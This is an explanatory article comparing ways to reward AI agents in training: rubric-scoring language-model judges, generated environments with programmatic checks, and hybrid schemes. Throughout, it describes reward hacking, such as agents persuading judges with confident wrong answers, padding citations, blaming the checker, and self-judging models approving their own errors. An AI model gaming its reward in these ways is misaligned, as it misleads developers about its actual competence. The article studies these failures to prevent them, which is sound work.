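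Paper Instruments considered two other sources of tasks. Records of real users are realistic, but users leave their assumptions unstated. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue, and a rubric based on that request would penalise an agent that ranked them by market value. Experts can write clearer tasks, but the company thought it too costly to maintain their breadth and quality by hand. Even a small number of expert tasks may help considerably, though. In *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), Mercor, which supplies expert data, reports that fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark informed by a survey of 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers from Mercor's own platform.

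Most of Paper Instruments' advice concerns the wording of criteria. In its example, an agent has to tell a company's board that it can now approve version 7 of a forecast and a general position for meetings with investors, but that lawyers must still clear the exact wording and the tables. A criterion that requires the phrase "sole forecast basis" and requires the approval request to come before the legal caveat rejects two of three complete answers. The criterion "Provides a useful forecast update for the board" accepts all three, but also accepts three answers that leave out half the message. Paper Instruments used a criterion that requires the agent to separate what the board can approve from what the lawyers must clear, in any words and any order.

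The product page for Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* gives these scores:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 Flash | Ultramarine 1 Flash | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI Knowledge Work (internal) | 52.0 | 59.3 | 7.3 |
| JobBench | 56.3 | 62.9 | 6.6 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 4.2 |
| FrontierFinance | 50.7 | 53.3 | 2.6 |
| DiligenceBench | 48.2 | 50.6 | 2.4 |
| AutomationBench | 48.8 | 50.2 | 1.4 |

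The average gain across the six benchmarks is 4.1 points. The largest gain is on Paper Instruments' own internal benchmark, and the average gain on the other five is 3.4 points. Paper Instruments ran the evaluation itself and took some of the original model's scores from public results, so the scores being compared may not come from identical test conditions.

The product page doesn't state whether programs, models or people graded each benchmark. If models did, some of the gain could come from the agent learning what model graders reward. Improvement on all six benchmarks is still reasonable evidence that judged rewards can train an office agent. But Paper Instruments reports no matching model trained on checkable tasks, so we can't tell from these results whether judged rewards work better than checks.

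### Rubrics that change during training

Someone who writes a rubric before training can't know which facts the agent will find or which tricks it will discover. And once every attempt meets a criterion, that criterion no longer helps the agent learn. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, therefore revised the rubrics throughout training. DR Tulu is a research agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long report with citations. Its training works as follows:

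1. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes initial criteria from what it finds. These stay in use throughout.
2. At each step, the agent makes several attempts at a question. GPT-4.1 compares them and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful findings that the existing rubric missed. Others penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate.
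3. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each attempt 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion.
4. The system deletes new criteria on which all the attempts got the same mark, and keeps a limited number of those with the widest spread of marks.

Shao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 16,000 attempts by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then raised its average score on four report-writing benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, close to OpenAI Deep Research's 64.9. These benchmarks also use rubrics, which people wrote or verified, so the tests resemble the training reward.

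Only a small part of the gain came from revising the rubrics. A run that used only the initial criteria finished as much as 2 points lower, though the difference was still growing. The initial criteria also mattered: in a shorter experiment, the score rose from 54.7 to only 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, to 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory, and to 56.7 with criteria based on a web search.

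The judge did not have to be stronger than the agent. DR Tulu was trained starting from Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B also wrote the criteria and judged the reports, the agent averaged 58.3 after 1,000 training steps, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

DR Tulu also provides evidence on whether skills transfer between the two kinds of task. Its reinforcement learning used only long reports, yet its average accuracy on short factual questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Bhattarai and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Rubric-Grounded RL*, where scores improved on mathematics and science tests unrelated to the documents behind the rubrics. In the other direction, Search-R1 and ASearcher, two open agents trained mainly on questions with short, checkable answers, averaged only 14.9 and 10.3 on the report-writing benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because the agents differ in other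 ways and neither produces citations, which one of the benchmarks scores. Still, the results give developers some reason to doubt that an agent trained only on checkable tasks will learn to write a good report.

### When the judge becomes the target

The main objection to judged rewards is that they encourage reward hacking. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Meta AI removed a section from a published computer-science paper and compared a model-written replacement with the original. Language-model judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the researchers gave a judge a standard rubric, it scored the model-written section higher every time, so a model trained on those scores would learn to write less like an expert.

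When Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write short stories scored by a fixed rubric, the reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that beat the original model's did not consistently improve.

Developers who favour judges reply that they can correct a judge, or change what it looks for, before the agent learns to exploit it. Meta's researchers adjusted their graders to prefer the experts' writing and reported substantial gains for a model trained on the new scores. But their evidence from human judgments is slight. Novaknown counts 38, and in 18 of them the researchers were rating sections of their own papers. Bhattarai and colleagues instead give the judge source documents that the agent never sees, so it can check the agent's claims against the facts.

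Motwani and colleagues change the judge's criteria as they train a model to write stories. The judge compares stories in pairs, at first on a single criterion. Every 100 steps they add another, which gets half the total weight while the earlier ones split the rest equally. By the time the model starts to overfit to one criterion, most of its reward depends on others. Training with a fixed rubric stopped helping within a few hundred steps, while this method was still improving the stories after 1,000. On FictionBench, a test of short fiction, the resulting model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for a model trained with a fixed rubric. The judge in training was Qwen3-4B, but GPT-5.2 judged these comparisons, so the model had learned more than the preferences of its own judge.

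## The case for building more tasks that a program can check

Some developers distrust judges but also think that too few tasks come with a reliable check. People have written such tasks for only a few kinds of workplace; τ²-bench, for example, has three environments. These developers want to create more of them, mostly by having language models write the software, data, instructions and checks.

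DeepSeek makes the strongest claim for this approach in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). After the model's initial training on text and images, the company used standard algorithms and focused on generating tasks and environments. It credits generated data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from this stage. Because this includes generated data of every kind, the claim doesn't show how much checkable environments contributed.

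*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek took a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it only on generated tasks such as trip planning. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use, τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. A related model, whose reinforcement learning covered only code and search, showed no improvement on them. The two runs differed in more than their tasks, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that more coding tasks alone will produce a good office agent, and therefore a reason to build other kinds of tasks.

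### Four ways to make a checkable task

Software repair is the oldest source of tasks that a program can check, because code often comes with tests. Developers can create these tasks by adding bugs to working code and keeping the tests that catch them. SWE-smith, one of the task sets in Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, has 88,130 tasks made this way, in eight programming languages. Developers can also use past repairs, because a project's history holds the faulty code, the fix and the tests that came with it. A program can restore the faulty code and hide the fix and the tests from the agent. SWE-rebench-V2 contains 32,079 tasks of this kind.

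The hard part of building these tasks is often getting old software to run again. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that installs what each project needs and works out how to start its tests. The share of projects it set up successfully rose from 16.5% to 57.2%, and the team built over 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes another open model, reports more than 10,000 environments in nine languages.

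A second method is to generate a whole application, including its database, tools, tasks and checks. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that keep the application simple enough to check. AgentScaler treats every tool as a read or a write on a database. AutoWebWorld represents a website as a fixed set of states with permitted moves between them, so a program can list the routes to a goal. In *Agent-World* (2026), an agent fills the databases with information it collects from the web, which should make them less artificial.

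Developers can also write checkers for software that already exists. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for 33 desktop applications. For each one, a coding agent writes commands that read the application's internal state, for instance through a browser's debugging interface or the database behind its settings. A task generator then proposes tasks without seeing these commands, so that it doesn't just propose whatever is easy to check. If a task's result can be inspected but no command covers it, the coding agent writes a new one. This produced 1,000 tasks with an average of 6.9 checks each. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the tasks.

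Finally, a language model can simulate the environment by generating a response to each of the agent's actions, so nobody has to write an application. But every step needs another model call, and the simulator's responses may contradict each other, such as by showing a cancelled order as open again. A simulated shop also has no real database for a program to inspect.

### Agent World Model, from a website's name to a working application

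Wang and colleagues' Agent World Model, which supplied an earlier example of 1,000 generated environments, shows how a whole application comes into being. GPT-5 does the writing, in this order:

1. **Scenario.** Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, the model proposes applications such as shops and travel services. A filter keeps those whose users mainly create, read, change and delete records. The system also removes near-duplicates and limits crowded categories, which leaves 1,000.
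2. **Tasks.** The model writes ten requests that a user of each application might make, 10,000 in all. It assumes that the user has logged in, and it avoids tasks that consist of clicking through pages.
3. **Database.** The model works out which tables these tasks need. A shop whose customers want refunds needs tables for orders and payments.
4. **Sample data.** It fills the tables so that every task is possible. An agent can't cancel an order that doesn't exist.
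5. **Tools.** It first specifies each tool's inputs and outputs, then writes the code. An average application has 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code.
6. **Check.** For each task, it writes a program that compares the database before and after the attempt and extracts the evidence of success or failure.

The system runs each piece of code as soon as the model writes it. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries to fix the code, up to five times. Most code ran on the first attempt, and the average was 1.13 attempts. To save money, Wang and colleagues accepted an error rate of up to 10% at each stage.

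The total cost was $57.09 per 100 samples. If a sample is one application with its tasks, all 1,000 cost about $570. The tool specifications were the most expensive part, at $23.74, while the checks cost $2.21.

Code that runs may still do the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues had two models inspect a sample of 100 environments, and compared the results with those for *EnvScaler*, whose 191 generated environments were the closest alternative:

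| Defect | Inspector | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments with at least one bug | GPT-5.1 | 74% | 88% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 83% |
| Bugs per environment | GPT-5.1 | 4.13 | 1.82 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.70 | 2.21 |
| Tasks that defects made impossible | GPT-5.1 | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.5% | 46.8% |

Many of the bugs in Agent World Model are minor. When people inspected them, 44% were failures to handle unusual inputs, such as a missing value. Blocked tasks matter more. In GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so at best a blocked task wastes computing power. It can also do harm if the scorer gives some of those attempts partial credit and the agent learns from the differences.

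Blocked tasks also make difficulty hard to measure. Between 24% and 28% of the training tasks were never solved during training, depending on the agent's size. Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that their tasks are challenging. But if 11.5% to 14% of tasks are impossible, these could account for around half of the unsolved ones.

EnvScaler has fewer bugs per environment but many more blocked tasks, perhaps because of what its developers tested. One model calls an environment's tools 100 times, sometimes with deliberately bad requests such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. A second model reads the tool's code and the change in the environment's state, and decides whether the tool behaved correctly. EnvScaler keeps environments that pass at least 85% of these tests. Testing took about three quarters of the roughly $1 that each environment cost, but it covered individual tool calls.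 An environment can pass even though nobody could complete one of its tasks. (The comparison comes from the developers of the rival system and relies on models' readings of the code, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

### Does the training carry over?

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 526 of their environments, because they lacked the computing power to use all 1,000. They then tested the agents on three benchmarks that had played no part in building the environments. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls tools correctly, τ²-bench tests customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online services. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks with GPT-5 simulating the environment, and also tested EnvScaler's published models. The scores are percentages:

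| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | Simulated environments | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| | 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| | 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | – | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| | 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| | 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | – | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| | 8B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
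| | 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | – | 12.3 |

Agent World Model beat both the untrained model and the simulated environments in all nine rows. This is good evidence that an agent can learn something general from software full of small bugs. Training in the simulated environments brought real gains in some rows and losses in others.

However, the large gains on BFCLv3 come almost entirely from questions that need a single exchange. On questions that take several turns, the 8B model's score rose only from 43.9% to 45.0%, and the 4B model's fell slightly. Wang and colleagues also penalised badly formatted tool calls during training, so part of what the models learned may just be how to format calls correctly. On τ²-bench, which does require long interactions, the 8B model improved by 9.3 points on simple tasks and 4.5 on hard ones.

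EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench. It derived its environments from existing task collections, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these environments may overlap with the benchmark. Another possible reason is that EnvScaler's training included conversations with a simulated customer, while Agent World Model's did not. EnvScaler also trained its models to imitate a stronger model's attempts before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the environments.

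EnvScaler's experiments suggest that overlap can't explain all of the improvement on BFCLv3. Imitation training on the half of its environments least similar to those in BFCLv3's multi-turn questions worked about as well as training on the most similar half. EnvScaler reports that the 8B model improved from 28.9% to 41.9% on the multi-turn questions. It doesn't report results on the single-exchange questions, where Wang and colleagues found a steep decline.

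Training on a wider variety of environments also seems to help. When Wang and colleagues trained the 4B model on 10 environments, its scores fell severely, probably because it adapted too closely to them. With 100 environments it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further. Three data points are too few to show where the gains would stop. In EnvScaler, by contrast, the largest gain came from the first 20 environments, but that was for imitation, where the model copies a stronger model's attempts and has less opportunity to go wrong by itself.

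In Agent World Model, a language-model judge makes the final decision on the main reward, which Wang and colleagues found more effective than using code alone. This complicates the case for programmatic checks. The paper's environments support the case for generating tasks, but they are weaker evidence on whether generated checks can work without a judge.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

DeepSeek relied more heavily on code for the generated tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. One example asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner must together cost less than 350, both restaurants must have a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120. Cheaper hotels have looser limits. An agent has to search through many combinations to plan the trip, but a program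 can check a finished itinerary quickly.

The agent that builds these tasks writes each one together with a solution and a checker:

1. It collects data from the internet and stores it in a database, then writes tools for querying it.
2. It proposes an easy task, a program that solves it and a program that checks the answer. The solving program may use only the tools and ordinary calculation, so it can't read the answer directly from the database.
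3. It runs both programs. If the checker rejects the solution, it revises one or the other until they agree.
4. It makes the task harder, adds tools if necessary and repeats the process.

DeepSeek then had its own model attempt every task 100 times and discarded the tasks it never solved. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 solved 62% on the first attempt and an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12%, so a model can apparently help build tasks that are difficult for itself.

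These tasks were a small part of a training mixture of about 85,000 tasks, which also included about 50,000 search questions and 25,000 software repairs. By the time of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company was training the model to construct tasks, and rewarding it when they were difficult and correct. The company also imitates the interfaces of business software that its employees and partners use, and turns their complaints about the model's failures into new environments.

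*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its model, describes a similar effort. Several agents write files and fill databases according to a shared plan, and another checks for contradictions in names, dates and totals. Xiaomi also collects requests from its employees and derives coding tasks from features in existing programs. Both companies still depend on real work to decide what to generate.

### Who checks the checker?

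The simplest test of a checker uses two states of the environment. Let $R$ be the checker, $E_0$ the state before the agent does anything and $E^*$ the state after a known correct solution. *UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires

$$R(E_0) = 0 \qquad R(E^*) = 1$$

The checker must fail an agent that does nothing and pass the reference solution. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) likewise discards any generated environment whose own solution fails its tests.

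Prime Intellect applied both tests to existing collections of software repairs. In July 2026 it brought 23 task sets together behind one interface, with about 198,000 software tasks, 28,600 tasks in a command-line terminal and 137,600 search tasks, or roughly 365,000 in total. It ran known fixes through the scoring system, repeated failures up to ten times to identify unreliable tests, and looked for tasks that an agent could pass without changing anything. Some sets also went through other filters. The numbers that remained vary widely:

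| Task set | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego (real data) | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

The total of 365,000 still counts all 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench-V2, so the number of tasks ready for training is considerably smaller.

Even a task that passes both tests can have a bad checker. In the refund example, a program that checks only whether Ana's kettle order has the status "cancelled" would fail the untouched database and pass the correct solution. But it would also pass an agent that cancelled both the kettle order and her lamp order. If the same model writes the solution and the checker, it may misread the instructions the same way in both, and the wrong solution will pass. *UI-Mate* therefore has a separate stage to examine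 whether the checker matches the instructions.

The opposite error, rejecting a correct fix, is just as hard to find this way. Prime Intellect points out that tests written for a past fix may require a particular error message or internal function name. The original fix passes these tests by definition, but an equally good one fails if it words the message differently.

Finding these errors requires other attempts at the task. For *MiMo-V2.6*, a coding agent tries every task four times. An auditing agent reads the instructions, the tests and all four attempts, works out what a correct solution needs, and compares its verdicts with the rewards. If they differ, the task goes back for review. Wei and colleagues do something similar for desktop software, with about 15 trial tasks per application. A model evaluates each attempt criterion by criterion. Where its result differs from the program's,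 the system decides whether the program was wrong and, if so, repairs it.

In both cases a language model reviews the programmatic check. Supporters can answer that this is a much safer job for a model than scoring every attempt. The auditor examines each task before training, along with its tests and several attempts, and people can review the disagreements. The agent being trained also gets no reward for persuading the auditor. This argument is weaker when a model learns to build tasks, as in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. If another model decides whether a task is correct, the task builder could learn to produce tasks that only look correct.

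### Veritas: writing a checker without the answer

Tasks from real work often have no reference solution, which rules out the simplest tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model can write a checker for such a task. The model gets the instructions and the starting environment, but no solution, official test or attempt at the task.

Veritas gives an ordinary coding agent three things to help it write checkers. The first is a description of the evidence the checker will receive, with a rule to trust the database over the transcript, since an agent can claim to have cancelled a booking without doing so. The second is a library of 19,603 professional rules, because the instructions may leave out a requirement, such as a confirmation for a refund. The third is a set of nine principles, such as judging results rather than methods and accepting correct work in an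 unexpected form. If the finished checker crashes or accepts an attempt known to be wrong, Veritas has the model rewrite it once.

To measure the checkers, Zhang and colleagues needed trustworthy verdicts to compare them with. They used the benchmarks' official checkers, but only on tasks that passed further tests. For example, the official checker had to accept the reference solution and give the same result three times, and people settled any verdict that contradicted what an attempt should have received. They then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

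$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of attempts on which the two checkers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each checker passes half of the attempts and they agree on 80%, then $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as wrong.

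| Benchmark | Tasks | Best ordinary coding agent | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science | 39 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

All of these used GLM-5.2. The first two benchmarks helped shape Veritas, so the last two better indicate how it would do on new tasks. Its agreement on those two is only moderate. On Terminal-Bench, its checkers accepted just 45% of the reference solutions. A developer who has a reference solution can at least discard a checker that rejects it, but a developer without one would not know the checker was faulty.

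Adding more checks can make checking less accurate. Without the nine principles, Veritas wrote more conditions for τ²-bench and rejected more correct work, and kappa fell from 0.787 to 0.250. Without the library, kappa fell to 0.472. But part of the library comes from τ²-bench's own airline and banking material, excluding the airline tasks in the evaluation. The library might help much less in a field where nobody has written down the rules.

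Veritas's advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI's coding agent wrote better checkers than Veritas on all three benchmarks with enough results to compare. Most of the attempts in these tests were artificial, such as a reference solution with one file corrupted, and a real agent's mistakes may be harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained an agent on the generated checks.

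*EnvHarness* (2026), from Google Cloud AI Research and two universities, avoids the problem by keeping checkers that people wrote. It wraps an existing environment and changes the starting state, the available actions or the environment's responses, but leaves the check for success unchanged. Agents trained in the altered environments beat those trained in the originals on all five benchmarks, by up to 9.0 points on unfamiliar tasks. This method gets more training out of a good checker, but only where one already exists.

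### What a good task is worth

AI companies already pay a great deal for people to build these environments. Barber and Denain collected these prices from interviews and published estimates in early 2026:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
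| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |

Sellers of environments include new specialist companies and older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge. AI companies also build environments themselves, which keeps their training priorities secret, and work with software companies that know their own products. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. That is small compared with computing costs, which they put at about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026.

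A generated application is far cheaper than these, at a dollar or less, but training on its tasks is expensive. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that a company spends around $2,400 on computing power for each task during training. At that rate, a set in which 14% of tasks are impossible would waste an average of $336 per task, more than the cheapest human-made tasks cost. At the share of blocked tasks that Wang and colleagues measured in EnvScaler, the waste would exceed $1,100 per task. These are upper limits, since a developer can stop using a task that the model never solves, and small models cost less to train. Even so, it is probably worth spending far more on testing a task than on writing it.

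People also find it hard to maintain quality. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees called this the main obstacle to growth, and one researcher complained that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. One worry is that contractors secretly have language models do the work.

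### New kinds of work, or more of the same

Generated tasks now cover new subjects. Agent World Model includes finance, travel and social media as well as shopping. But its first filter keeps only applications built around records, the kind that suits a database check. It leaves out web search and tasks that an agent should refuse. EnvScaler also has little support for open-ended environments such as web search. A thousand record-based applications give an agent more varied practice at changing records correctly, but no practice at tasks such as writing a persuasive memo.

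Sometimes a better check makes it possible to train agents in a new field. The MiMo team wanted to train agents to reproduce security flaws by finding an input that makes a program crash in a particular way. Complex programs can crash for many reasons, so a crash alone is weak evidence that the agent has reproduced the right flaw. Comparing the program with its repaired version can also mislead, because the repair may be incomplete or the new version may contain unrelated changes. A language-model judge gave different verdicts on the same input. The team instead checks whether the error's type and location match the original bug report, a rule that works on tens of thousands of known flaws.

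The same team turned some visual work into checkable tasks by asking the agent to copy an existing design, so that a program can compare the pixels. It found no similar check for original designs, so judges score those individually and against each other. In its office tasks, code checks database values and file formats, while a model marks the more open-ended criteria. *GLM-5* includes an environment for making slides in which a program checks the rendered layout, but that check can't measure whether the slides make a good argument.

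Prime Intellect's collection has the same division. According to its descriptions, at least 90,000 of its search tasks, about a quarter of the whole collection, use a judge to decide whether an answer is acceptable. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies generation to web design, supplying pages for an agent to build or repair. Part of the reward still comes from a judge, so the system calibrates its graders against experts and withdraws an environment when the judge's scores drift from a separate control measure.

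## The case for combining checks and judges

Most developers who generate checkable tasks still use a judge somewhere, as in Agent World Model and MiMo. Developers who favour *hybrid rewards*, which combine a programmatic check with a judge, think most agent training should use them.

Supporters of combining programmatic checks with language-model judges argue that the two miss different errors, so one may catch a bad attempt that the other accepts. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, finds that the tension between reliable rewards and scalable ones is pushing developers towards designs with several tiers.

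There are at least five such designs, and they can treat the same attempt in opposite ways.

### Four attempts, five designs

Suppose a company asks an agent to compare a month of invoices with its bank payments, enter the unexplained difference in a spreadsheet and write a note about it. A program compares the amount with the correct one and returns $c$, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A judge reads the note and the trajectory and returns $j$, a score from 0 to 1.

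One attempt has the right amount and a clear note. Another has the right amount, but its note doesn't name the suppliers. A third has the wrong amount and a confident, well-organised note. The last is entirely correct, but the agent typed "€1,250" instead of "1250", so the check rejects it.

| | Formula | Correct and tidy | Correct but careless | Wrong but persuasive | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
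| *Check* | $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Judge* | $j$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gating | $c(1+j)/2$ | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding | $(c+j)/2$ | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Arbitration | Judge's verdict after reading the check's evidence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Capping | $j$ if $c=1$, otherwise the lower of $j$ and 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Routing to the check | $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Routing to the judge | $j$ | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

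**Gating** gives the judge's bonus only to attempts that pass the check, so a failed attempt can't earn the bonus by persuading the judge. Among attempts that pass, training can still favor tidy work over careless work, which a check alone can't do. Masud and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, which trains models to write code and rewards good reasoning only when the code runs successfully. They recommend this kind of correctness filter for most software tasks where a program can run the result. *Chaining the Evidence*, a paper on search agents, describes giving rubric rewards to every attempt as a variant of its standard method. The drawback of gating is that when a faulty check rejects correct work, the judge can't correct the mistake.

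**Adding** gives the judge some influence even when the check fails. With a weight $w$ on the check, the reward is

$$r = wc + (1-w)j$$

A failed attempt can earn at most $1-w$, and a successful one earns at least $w$. If $w$ is above 0.5, no failure can outscore a success, whatever the judge's score. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentTune, a software library that combines rewards in this way. In its calculator agent example, the right answer has a weight of 0.8 and using the calculator has a weight of 0.2. The score from SWE-RM, a learned judge for coding agents, is also added to the reward.

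**Arbitration** is the only design that can get all four attempts right. A good judge sees that the check expected 1250 and found "€1,250", and recognises a formatting problem. But the two entries of 0 and 1 in the table depend on the judge reading the evidence correctly. A less careful judge might believe the persuasive note over the check, or accept the check's rejection without asking why. The agent could also learn to cheat in a new way, by writing notes that blame the check.

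**Capping** uses the judge's score but limits it when the answer fails a rule. AgentTune has such a rule for agents that answer questions from retrieved documents. If the answer shares no vocabulary with the retrieved text, its score can't exceed 0.2. This catches answers invented without using the sources, but not an answer that quotes the right contract and misreads it, because the words overlap. The table is based on a rule that detects the wrong amount, so it makes capping look better than it would with AgentTune's rule.

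Lyngkhoi and colleagues also change the judge's prompt at random so that an agent can't adapt to one wording, and they lower the score of an agent that retrieves too much. They intend the judge mainly for evaluation, because calling a commercial model for every training attempt is slow and adds little. They suggest using a small text classifier for training instead.

**Routing** sends tasks that a program can check to the program and other tasks to the judge. Each attempt still has only one scorer, so nothing corrects that scorer's mistakes. AgentOmnia's router, which sends an attempt to a judge when a rule fails to run, would not help with the rejected spreadsheet, because the rule ran normally and gave the wrong answer.

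### What the training algorithm does with the result

GRPO rewards each attempt relative to the rest of its group, so raw rewards can mislead. If the four attempts form one group, adding gives the wrongly rejected attempt a reward of 0.45 against a mean of 0.64. Its advantage is −0.83, only a little better than the −0.99 it gets under gating, so training still discourages correct work. Routing to the judge gives the persuasive failure an advantage of +0.15 and the correct but careless attempt an advantage of −1.68.

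The designs differ more on hard tasks. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail the check, and the judge gives 0.8 to a persuasive one and 0.1 to each of the others. Gating gives all eight a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing. Adding gives 0.40 to the persuasive attempt and 0.05 to each of the others. The persuasive attempt then has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone genuine success would have.

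Capping doesn't prevent this either. The persuasive attempt gets 0.2 and the others get 0.1, but dividing by the standard deviation still gives the persuasive attempt an advantage of +2.65. Without the division, the cap would cut that advantage from 0.61 to 0.09. A developer who uses a cap should therefore check how the training algorithm scales rewards.

If the judge is right that one of the eight attempts came closer to succeeding, adding has an advantage because it lets the agent learn from that information, which gating discards.

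### Anchoring a judge to checkable outcomes

The five designs combine two scores after an attempt. A developer can also use checks earlier, to train the judge itself.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on an open model with a trillion parameters, describes an early large-scale example of combining verifiable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward". According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the report, mathematics, coding and logic puzzles received pass-or-fail rewards. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model acted as its own critic and compared pairs of responses using rubrics. Throughout training, Moonshot also refined the critic using attempts at checkable tasks that a program had already marked as passed or failed.

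A judge that gets better at recognising correct code or mathematics may also get better at judging work that has no answer key. This is plausible for skills such as noticing a contradiction or an unsupported step, but less so for taste, since learning to recognise a correct proof gives a judge little help in recognising a dull story.

*SWE-Critix* (2026) shows how anchoring can work in detail. It trains a judge to read a coding agent's trajectory and answer yes or no to whether the agent succeeded. The judge first learns by imitation from a small part of the training data, which includes written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then uses the other 91.3%, which has test results but no reasoning. The judge's reward is

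$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the judge's answer matches the tests} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A penalty keeps the judge from drifting too far from the model that imitation produced.

If the judge assigns an attempt a probability $p$ of passing, a yes earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, and a no earns $1 - 2p$. The judge therefore does best by answering yes whenever $p$ is above one half. The formula treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad, which may not suit a developer who plans to train an agent on the verdicts. A judge can also score well by always answering no when most attempts fail. If 90% fail, it averages +0.8. *SWE-Critix* reports precision and recall separately for passing and failing attempts, which would expose such a judge.

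Anchoring also passes the tests' mistakes on to the judge. If a project's tests require one particular error message, the judge loses a point each time it accepts a good fix with different wording. Occasional random errors matter less, because the right answer still earns a higher reward on average. But a consistent error trains the judge to repeat it, so an anchored judge may not help when a faulty check rejects correct work.

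### What recent open models use

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routing each task to a check or a judge. Rules and test cases score tasks that are easy to verify, and a *generative reward model*, a judge that reasons in words, scores the rest using rubrics. DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward models it used for R1. Those models output a single number and need many human annotations.

The new judge is the model being trained. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train both the model's judging and its ordinary work, and says that this makes the scores highly robust and requires few human annotations. The judge improves as the model's reasoning improves, but it also shares the model's misconceptions. An agent that misunderstands a tax rule may write the error into a memo and then mark the memo correct. A programmatic check is useful partly because it doesn't learn from the same source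 as the agent.

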